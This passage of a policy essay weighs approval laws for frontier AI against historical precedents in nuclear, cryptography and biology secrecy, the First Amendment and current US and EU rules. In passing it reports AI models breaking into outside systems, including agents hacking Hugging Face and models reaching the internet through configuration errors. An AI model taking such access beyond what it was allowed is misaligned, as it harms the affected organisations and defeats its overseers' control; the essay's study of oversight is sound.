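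Inspectors also lack a reliable list of buildings. The 2023 estimate of about 500 large sites had a range of 335 to 1,325, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and it covered only facilities labelled as data centres. Chip sales records could help fill the gap, but American records will be less useful as China makes more of its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy under licence.

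Even an inspector with full access to a model might not be able to tell what it could do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Researchers have no comparable measurement for AI, because their methods for working out what happens inside a model don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

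Rules on research would be harder still to check, since a few people may be able to develop a better training method with little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying such rules, including a group for finding covert projects. The mechanisms were chosen from a larger set by informally weighing their costs and benefits, so the length of the list is not evidence that they would work.

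### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, at the end of that month's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue, with the next meeting due by November.

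*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages about the two countries' AI dialogue. In them, both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promises to limit what it builds or to admit inspectors.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that they should next go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Releases would be comparatively easy to cover in an agreement, because each government could see when the other's companies had published something. The governments would still need evidence that the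 published model was the one officials had tested.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

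The understanding covers who decides to attack, so either country could comply and still train any model in secret. It may not guarantee much human control either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

The United States and China confirmed 27 November for their next AI dialogue, udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Trump has said that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he opposes what he calls globalist regulation. A treaty with inspections of military data centres seems unlikely any time soon.

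### Does a military exemption make a civilian rule useless?

Other civilian regulators manage with military exemptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't license the navy's reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't certify fighter jets, yet few people think this is a reason to stop licensing power stations or certifying airliners. The comparison is weaker for AI, because thieves can copy a military model and use it anywhere. But it's still useful to stop a company from giving a dangerous model to millions of people, even if an army has a similar one.

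The exemption would do more damage if companies could move their ordinary work under it. At present, defence contracts are too small to tempt them away from public sales. The full $200 million that the Pentagon offered Anthropic in 2025 would be about 0.3% of a year's revenue at the company's August 2026 rate. A company that mainly wanted a model for its own research might still call the project defence work and avoid any rule on internal use. Congress could prevent this by exempting only the copy the military holds and keeping the developer's copy under the civilian rule.

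Critics also need to show that requiring approval would make military work more secret. If an army would train the same model just as secretly without the rule, the rule did not cause the secrecy. The rule would increase secret development if developers who were denied approval for public release became more willing to sell to the military, or if skilled staff left for secret government projects. Both could happen, and a regulator should watch for them, but neither follows from the military's exemption.

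If the United States required approval only for publication, a rival state that kept developing AI in secret would gain little military advantage. American developers could keep training models, and if Congress exempted military supply, the Pentagon could use them before the public could. A regulator that blocked publication of a model's weights would also keep them from foreign armies, unless spies stole them. But if a rule stopped training, the rival might overtake the United States without anyone noticing.

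## What happened when other fields controlled publication or research?

Nobody has seen how AI companies behave under an approval law, but scientists in other fields have worked under controls on what they could publish or do. Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret in 1939. American officials tried to restrict cryptography from the 1970s to the 1990s, and biologists argued over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012. The Soviet Union secretly broke a treaty banning biological weapons, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of two babies.

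### The physicists' agreement of 1939

Early in 1939 physicists learned that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it would start a chain reaction and perhaps lead to a bomb. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes writing to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February to suggest that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the danger proved real.

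In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct the plan that followed. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would prove who had been first. The journals would not print the papers, but trusted laboratories would get copies. The plan had no legal force. Szilard's colleagues at Columbia University asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers, and leading British physicists agreed to help.

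Joliot refused in early April. According to Weart, he disliked secrecy in science, doubted that everyone would keep quiet, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. An inaccurate American press release had also convinced his team that the important facts were already leaking. The US government's 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* published before all the Americans had joined. Either way, the French thought others would publish if they didn't.

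One laboratory's refusal was enough to defeat the agreement. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries started official research.

A second attempt to restrict publication on fission succeeded. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans mostly carried on. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists, which decided what they could print. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April and Weart to about June. Breit told the editors he expected the papers to appear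 eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission, without government involvement.

Control of publication started slightly too late. In June two Berkeley physicists had published a paper in the *Physical Review* on the first step towards making plutonium, because neither had seen the connection with fission.

Withholding results did not slow the physicists' research much. Governments took over the funding, so physicists no longer needed publications to pay for their work, and they continued it in secret. After the war, the US Army itself wanted to release much of what scientists had withheld (APS News, 2024).

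### Did the silence mislead German scientists?

One withheld result has become a famous argument for scientific secrecy. A nuclear reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia found that carbon absorbed very few, so graphite might work. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in graphite, and the German programme relied on heavy water but could never get enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

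Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They translated the German reports and recalculated the measurements. Both sides had worked out absorption from how far neutrons travelled through graphite:

*σ<sub>a</sub>* = 1 / (3*N*<sup>2</sup>*σ<sub>s</sub>L*<sup>2</sup>)

Here *σ<sub>a</sub>* measures how readily an atom absorbs a neutron, *σ<sub>s</sub>* how readily it scatters one, *N* is the density of atoms and *L* is the distance. Both sides used a value of *σ<sub>s</sub>* that was about a fifth too low, so both overestimated absorption. With the modern value, Bothe's absorption figure falls from 9.2 to 7.7 millibarns, which is still nearly twice the corrected figure of 4.1 for the purest American graphite of 1942.

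So Bothe's graphite really was much worse. It contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The German army took account of it in its February 1942 review but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. American manufacturers had found unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its American coke imports in January 1940 and needed the coke it had for steel.

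The older story is hard to defend because the imports ended before Fermi had a result to hide. In 1939, Werner Heisenberg had also predicted almost exactly the American figure for pure carbon. Publication would have confirmed his prediction and might have encouraged a search for better graphite, but it would not have supplied the coke. Park and colleagues can't rule out that the silence had some effect, but they show that it was probably small.

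### What Georgy Flerov noticed

The halt in publishing nuclear research may have alerted Soviet scientists to the Western bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and found that they no longer carried papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research. This account comes from *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short popular article from Scientific Russia.

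It is doubtful that Flerov's inference made any difference. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* confirms that he wrote to Stalin but says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. In the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian gives spies a larger role. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a Soviet agent in October 1941. Nothing happened at first, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project on 28 September 1942, after intelligence about German work arrived by another route.

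Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* recounts how bitterly Russians have argued about how much of their bomb came from scientists and how much from spies. Flerov's story appeals to those who favour the scientists. It shows, at least, that an expert can learn from a gap in the literature. Breit's committee kept a whole subject out of print, which made the gap easy to see. A rule that held back an occasional AI paper would reveal much less.

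Openness helped the Soviet physicists too. In his interview, Holloway describes how two of them used a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls had wondered whether he should publish it.

### Codes and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s, governments did most advanced work on codes in secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Three MIT researchers turned the idea into a practical system, RSA, in 1977. The NSA, which breaks other countries' codes, had reason to worry that foreigners would adopt it.

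In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography research at international meetings might break arms-export law. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, went ahead that October, but on a lawyer's advice he presented his students' papers himself. The government did not prosecute. In 1978 it imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices, including George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests.

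A study group that included the NSA's general counsel then looked for a compromise. In 1981 it proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse and publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers, and the field kept growing. Cryptographers held the first of their annual Crypto conferences in 1981.

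The agencies' own secret work was years ahead of academic research. Three mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out the main ideas behind public-key encryption by 1974, including a version of RSA in 1973. GCHQ did not disclose this until 1997. A review of publications would not have affected this work, because GCHQ had no need to publish it. Academics still reached the same results independently within about four years.

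In the 1990s the US government relied on export licences instead. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but usually had to weaken what they sold abroad, often to 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations. By 1999 an American survey had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

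The licences held back American sales of strong encryption abroad, but they did not stop foreign companies from writing their own. They also left a lasting weakness. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on the old export-grade keys.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the work in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Fewer than 600 people had confirmed H5N1 infections by the end of that year, but more than half of them had died. The virus did not spread easily between people, but a version that did might cause a deadly pandemic.

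In December 2011 a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details others would need to repeat the experiments. It had no legal power to require this. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which ended up lasting a year.

The panel's request was impractical because health officials watching for dangerous mutations needed the details, and the government had no workable way to share them with hundreds of people around the world while keeping them from everyone else. In March the panel reviewed revised papers and voted in favour of publishing both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his paper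 to an American journal, and granted it in April.

Attention then moved from publication to the experiments. On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let ten resume. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the government introduced a review that such projects had to pass to get federal funding.

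Work slowed at the affected laboratories because the researchers needed public grants and their universities could see what they were doing. The pause did not apply to the same experiments if they were funded privately or abroad. Secrecy continued under the review that replaced the pause. Officials did not announce that they had cleared Fouchier's and Kawaoka's projects to resume, and the public found out from a report in *Science* in February 2019. The government did not name the reviewers.

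### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which came into force in March 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale, even though it was one of the three governments that administered the treaty.

Soviet scientists had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In 1973 and 1974, after signing the treaty, the government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and drug factories. The wider programme, which also included military and agricultural laboratories, came to employ tens of thousands of people. They grew anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make bacteria that antibiotics couldn't kill.

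The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

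Much of the proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the laboratories and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British teams visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but Russia has never opened its main military sites to them. For well over a decade, none of the tens of thousands of employees publicly disclosed enough to settle the matter. This is a reason to be cautious about the earlier estimate that 200 people would probably leak a secret within a year. That estimate applied to a company in a country with whistleblower laws, whereas a Soviet scientist who leaked risked far more than a career.

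The Soviet biological weapons programme was secret long before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty gave the government a new reason to disguise the work as civilian research. The treaty covered the work itself, so it did not fail because of checking only at publication.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, edited human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child followed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. According to the Chinese authorities, He forged an ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in place of HIV-positive volunteers, whom Chinese rules barred from fertility treatment. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some tried to dissuade him, but none stopped him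 or told the public.

He Jiankui's own disclosures led to his exposure. He wanted recognition and had submitted a paper to *Nature*. On 8 November 2018 he also entered the experiment in a public registry of clinical trials, probably because medical journals expect it. A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and reported the experiment on 25 November, three days before he presented his work at a conference in Hong Kong.

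In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China made implanting edited embryos a crime from March 2021. No other births from edited embryos are publicly confirmed, though a scientist who didn't want fame might have kept one quiet.

### Which cases resemble AI?

| Case | What the rule covered | Who could inspect | Did people need to publish to benefit? | Result |
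|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Publication | Editors and reviewers, who saw only papers | Yes, until governments paid | Research went on in secret |
| Cryptography papers, 1977–81 | Publication, mostly by consent | The NSA, if authors sent papers | Academics did; spy agencies didn't | Open research grew |
| Encryption exports, 1990s | Foreign sales and online posting | Officials, for products on sale | Yes | Weaker exports and more foreign products |
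| H5N1, 2011–17 | Publication, then funding | Universities and funders | Yes | Work slowed |
| Soviet weapons, 1972–92 | The work itself | Nobody until 1991 | No | Work grew in secret |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | The work itself | University and hospital, which He deceived | Yes, for recognition | Work stopped after exposure |

Encryption export controls are the closest precedent for regulating a company that depends on selling its models. The product was software, companies made money only by selling it, and foreign rivals could write their own. The export licences changed what American companies sold much more than what anyone knew how to build. AI companies have fewer foreign competitors, which helps regulators, because a frontier model needs thousands of chips, while a few programmers could write a strong encryption program on ordinary computers.

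GCHQ is a better comparison for a developer that gains mainly from using its own models. It benefited from a valuable discovery that it kept secret for more than 20 years. AI companies are less able to keep secrets for that long, because employees change jobs and investors want results, but a few months of secrecy might be enough for them to benefit.

Flu laboratories resemble AI companies least of these cases, though controls on them appear to have worked. Virologists depend on grants, build their careers on publishing and work in buildings that safety officers visit. A public funder can pause their work by withholding money. Governments lack that leverage over a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, though they would have it over academic AI research.

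The Soviet case is most relevant to AI development by armed forces. A state that needs neither customers nor publications can break a ban on the work itself if nobody inspects, and it could break an AI agreement the same way because verification is limited. Biological weapons production is easier to hide than frontier AI training, since a weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory and needs little electricity. But even when a data centre is visible, outsiders may not know what work it is running.

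He Jiankui's case shows what a person will do to evade restrictions on his research when inspectors rely on documents he supplies. An AI company hiding an internal model would not share his wish for attention, so a regulator could not count on the company to reveal the model.

Little of the hidden work was a response to controls on publication. The physicists hid theirs because of the war, and GCHQ's mathematicians worked in secret because their employer always had. The Soviet programme and He's experiments evaded bans on the work itself. The critics' claim that publication rules miss secret work fits this history well, but their further claim that such rules cause secret work has much less support. However, successful concealment leaves no record, so it is probably more common than this history suggests.

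### What American law says about bans on speech

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits control over publication. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is made, because the public never sees what the censor removed and can't judge whether the decision was right. A government can sue or prosecute people after they publish a libel, but it can rarely stop them from publishing it.

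In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Later courts have often used his words as the test for whether the government can block publication.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is a rare case in which the government met the burden of justifying a ban on publication, at least for a while. *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a journalist who had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had created what Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, calls a sweeping new category of "restricted data". Officials treated such information as secret from the moment anyone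 thought of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files.

In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered *The Progressive* not to publish the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country build the bomb sooner, and that wrongly allowing publication could end in nuclear war. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue. The ban had lasted about six months, and no higher court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

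The case shows that a ban becomes weak when other people can reach the same answer independently. This applies more to AI methods, which researchers in many countries work on, than to a particular set of weights, which nobody can reproduce from public sources without an expensive training run.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint.

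The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, and Bernstein challenged those too. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with him, two to one. It objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline, and didn't provide for adequate review by a court. But that September the full appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before they did, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post most source code online after notifying officials. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

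Bernstein won in practice, but his case set no binding precedent. The government could still use export law to control AI in 2026, as it did when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Would an AI approval law survive?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect it would. Mark works at an AI safety group and Scher at MIRI, so neither is neutral about regulation. They divide the question by what the government restricts.

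Classifying AI research as secret would be the hardest to defend. It would directly prohibit people from sharing ideas, so the government would probably have to meet Justice Stewart's test. In 1979 the government could point to bombs that had already exploded. Mark and Scher note that nobody had comparable evidence of destruction by AI, and they doubt that a speculative danger would meet the test, even one that threatened human survival.

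Mark and Scher think algorithms for training and running models are probably protected too, because engineers write them for other engineers to read. They think weights are different, because weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and people don't use them to exchange ideas. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and read the *Bernstein* opinion as refusing to protect such code. That reading goes somewhat too far, since the judges limited their ruling to source code and did not need to decide whether object code is protected. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them might also have a better claim to protection than a company selling access.

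Mark and Scher rely on the rules for what they call administrative prior restraints, such as parade permits, in analyzing approval before release. Courts accept these restraints if the scheme sets clear standards, requires quick decisions, lets applicants go to court, and puts the burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The last condition creates a serious problem for approval, because the main reason to require approval is to make developers prove that their models are safe. The condition comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor must either go to court promptly and prove its case or let the film be shown. If judges treated AI models like films, a law could still make developers hand over evidence, but the developer would win if the evidence were evenly balanced, and an agency could not block a model by missing its deadline.

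According to Mark and Scher, these safeguards are unnecessary if a rule is content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what the speech says. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. An AI regulator could make a similar argument about a model that breaks into computers. That argument would be harder to make if the regulator's tests examined what a model writes, as a test for advice on biological weapons must.

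The government would then need a compelling reason and a rule that restricted little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think the danger of biological weapons would qualify as a compelling reason. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit even training in peaceful methods for groups the government had listed as terrorist, without proof that an attack was coming. They are less sure judges would accept the danger of losing control of an AI system as a compelling reason, because it might seem too abstract.

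This is a reasonable forecast, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, let alone whether an AI model is. A legal challenge could delay a law for years even if the government eventually won.

### Are models more like speech or drugs?

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, rejects the comparison with medicine altogether. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, he argues that a drug is a physical substance that enters the body, while a model is an information product, closer to software, publishing or speech. Americans have long refused to let the government approve publications in advance, and instead deal with fraud or defamation after publication. Even the narrow rule that former security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes.

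His argument is more about policy than constitutional law, and it doesn't depend on a court agreeing that weights are speech. The best part is his claim that once companies need permission to release a model, technical decisions become political, and an administration could hold up the products of a company it disliked. He cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and a court in California later ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully, which makes the worry hard to dismiss. China's review, with its questions about "core socialist values", shows how far officials can go in controlling what a model says.

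But a model, unlike a book, can also search a network for weaknesses and break in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, without anyone reading its output. Treating such an attack as speech would protect it just because the model carries it out by producing text. The comparison with publishing fits research papers best and a chatbot's political answers nearly as well, but it hardly fits an agent that acts on computers.

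Punishing harm afterwards, as the law usually does with speech, also works poorly when the damage could exceed what the company is worth or when nobody can recall the model's weights. Castro would instead have Congress pay for more testing by CAISI, in partnership with the developers, and strengthen the computer systems that models might attack. These measures would help under any law on release, but they wouldn't stop a company from publishing a model that had failed its tests.

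He adds that foreign open-weight models would remain available online, and compares this with encryption, where restrictions on American providers did little to stop determined criminals. The history of the 1990s partly supports him, but it also suggests a limit to the comparison. Strong encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and its spread made online banking and shopping safer. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would have no such benefit to offset the harm if it spread as widely.

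## Could approval apply before publication?

Most of the weaknesses of a publication rule come from its timing, which Congress could change. It could require permission earlier, before a developer trains a model or before its staff use one, just as drug law requires permission before human trials. It could also put inspectors inside the company, or give the company duties that apply whatever stage its models have reached.

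### Permission to train

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered licensing "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not all endorse every claim. They wanted regulators to act early because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. For the same reason, they defined frontier models as those that could have such abilities, whether or not anyone had found them. Their suggestions included assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in capability from one model to the next.

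The idea then lost support in Washington. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that opposed even state rules on frontier AI, and a growing consensus that developers should take the milder step of writing and publishing safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) outlined a fuller scheme that would cover only the largest projects. It would have two main approval points, before large-scale training and before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. Salvador counted developers who deploy without permission among the main difficulties.

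Before training, the regulator has no model to test, so it would have to judge the danger from the developer's plans and the results of earlier models, which are a poor guide. But it could check how well the company protects its weights, whether its test environments can reach the internet, and who has authority to stop a run. In 2026 Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems after a misunderstanding about internet access, and an OpenAI research model got online through a configuration error. An inspector could have looked for both problems beforehand. Dean Ball's objection that nobody can tell whether a system is safe without building much of it doesn't apply to these checks.

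The regulator could also give permission in steps. If a developer had to stop for tests each time training compute doubled, a run that grew from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations would stop three times.

A rule based on training compute goes out of date as developers need less computing to reach the same performance. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Biometric Update reports that the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. If the computing needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year, the rate that Stix and colleagues treat as normal, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after one year and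 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two. The new model would fall outside the law unless Congress had approved a lower threshold.

Dario Amodei's outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would require companies to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, according to Common Dreams. This is weaker than requiring approval, because a company that found a high risk could still proceed unless the model had reached one of the safety thresholds that Amodei also wants. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems so far, so a security inspector would have had many problems to examine.

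### Permission to use a model internally

Once training ends, a regulator deciding on internal use has much better evidence because the model can be tested. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would apply at this stage. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators based inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment, and the models would have to meet government standards. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Their account is less clear on whether the secretary could also stop internal use outside an emergency.

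The law would have to define when internal use begins. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model may pass gradually from experiments to everyday work, with no moment that clearly counts as deployment. Lawmakers could instead require developers to get permission before giving a model particular powers, such as changing the company's code or starting training runs. Somebody has to give the model access before it can do these things, and that leaves a record.

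Testing would have to stay exempt, because the regulator needs the results before it can decide. This is a serious exemption because three of the six main incidents before release happened during evaluations. A rule on internal use would not have addressed the break-in at Hugging Face unless it also set security standards for the tests.

Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can be used to help develop its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The earlier calculations assumed that a model is useful for six months and that its developer gets three-quarters of the value from internal use. If all that internal value came from building successors, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost the company 25% to 37.5% of the model's value, and a 14-day wait would cost about 6%. A one-month review before publication would cost it about 4%.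 The longer wait would therefore mainly affect AI research, which a publication rule would barely affect.

The SAFE draft goes further. According to Hashim and colleagues, it could let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what they put into development, and require a specified level of human oversight. They think CAISI could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs such as chips would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it exists, and experts disagree about how to measure its capabilities afterwards.

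### What present laws require of unpublished models

California, New York and the EU all regulate unpublished models to some extent, but none generally requires developers to get approval before using them.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, it must send state officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

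New York's RAISE Act, which WXXI News reported would take effect on 1 January 2027, is nearly identical to California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also makes large developers register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. California has no register but, unlike New York under RAISE, protects some whistleblowers.

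In Europe, the answer depends on how one reads the AI Act. The Act counts an AI system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use, which seems to include internal deployment in the EU. Systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt, but Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify. The rules for general-purpose models mention only placing a model on the market, but the Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is put into service. Most models that do real work inside a company have tools and connections attached, so Kwon and Casper expect the Act to cover most of them.

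Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before it is on the market, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But Kwon and Casper say that for purely internal systems, regulators mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results is due only when the model goes on the market. Yet they also interpret the preamble to mean that building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market. If so, the detailed report should be due then too, and a court or regulator may have to decide whether it is.

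The "own use" route also applies only to use in the EU, so it would not cover an American company that uses a model only in California. Much of the frontier research that worries people happens in America.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws, and of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, into three kinds. The most obvious is unclear scope. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE defines "extensively", so a company can't be sure whether it refers to how many staff use a model, how much they rely on it or how many hours it runs. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require every developer above its threshold to take part in government testing, but its ban on deploying without complying applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company that never released its model could ignore the testing requirement without triggering the ban.

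The laws also rely on assessments at fixed times, while internal models change constantly. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January and then gets new training, tools and connections every day in February. The company decides which changes are large enough to report. Each one may look trivial, but sixty improvements of 1% compound to about 82%. The EU's code handles this better, because a company must reassess a model when it gets new tools or more computing power, but it still relies largely on the company to judge whether its earlier safety argument has been undermined.

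Lack of information is the hardest of the three to fix. Users, rivals and journalists examine a released model, but a regulator may not know that an internal one exists. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because officials can't use their powers until they have the facts those powers are supposed to obtain.

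Identifying frontier developers is much easier than identifying their models. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five such developers in the United States, and officials could easily name them. New York's register will list the developers but not the systems they use. The quarterly reports contain each company's own summary of the risks, which nobody independently checks, but not the test data.

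### Evaluators, whistleblowers and auditors

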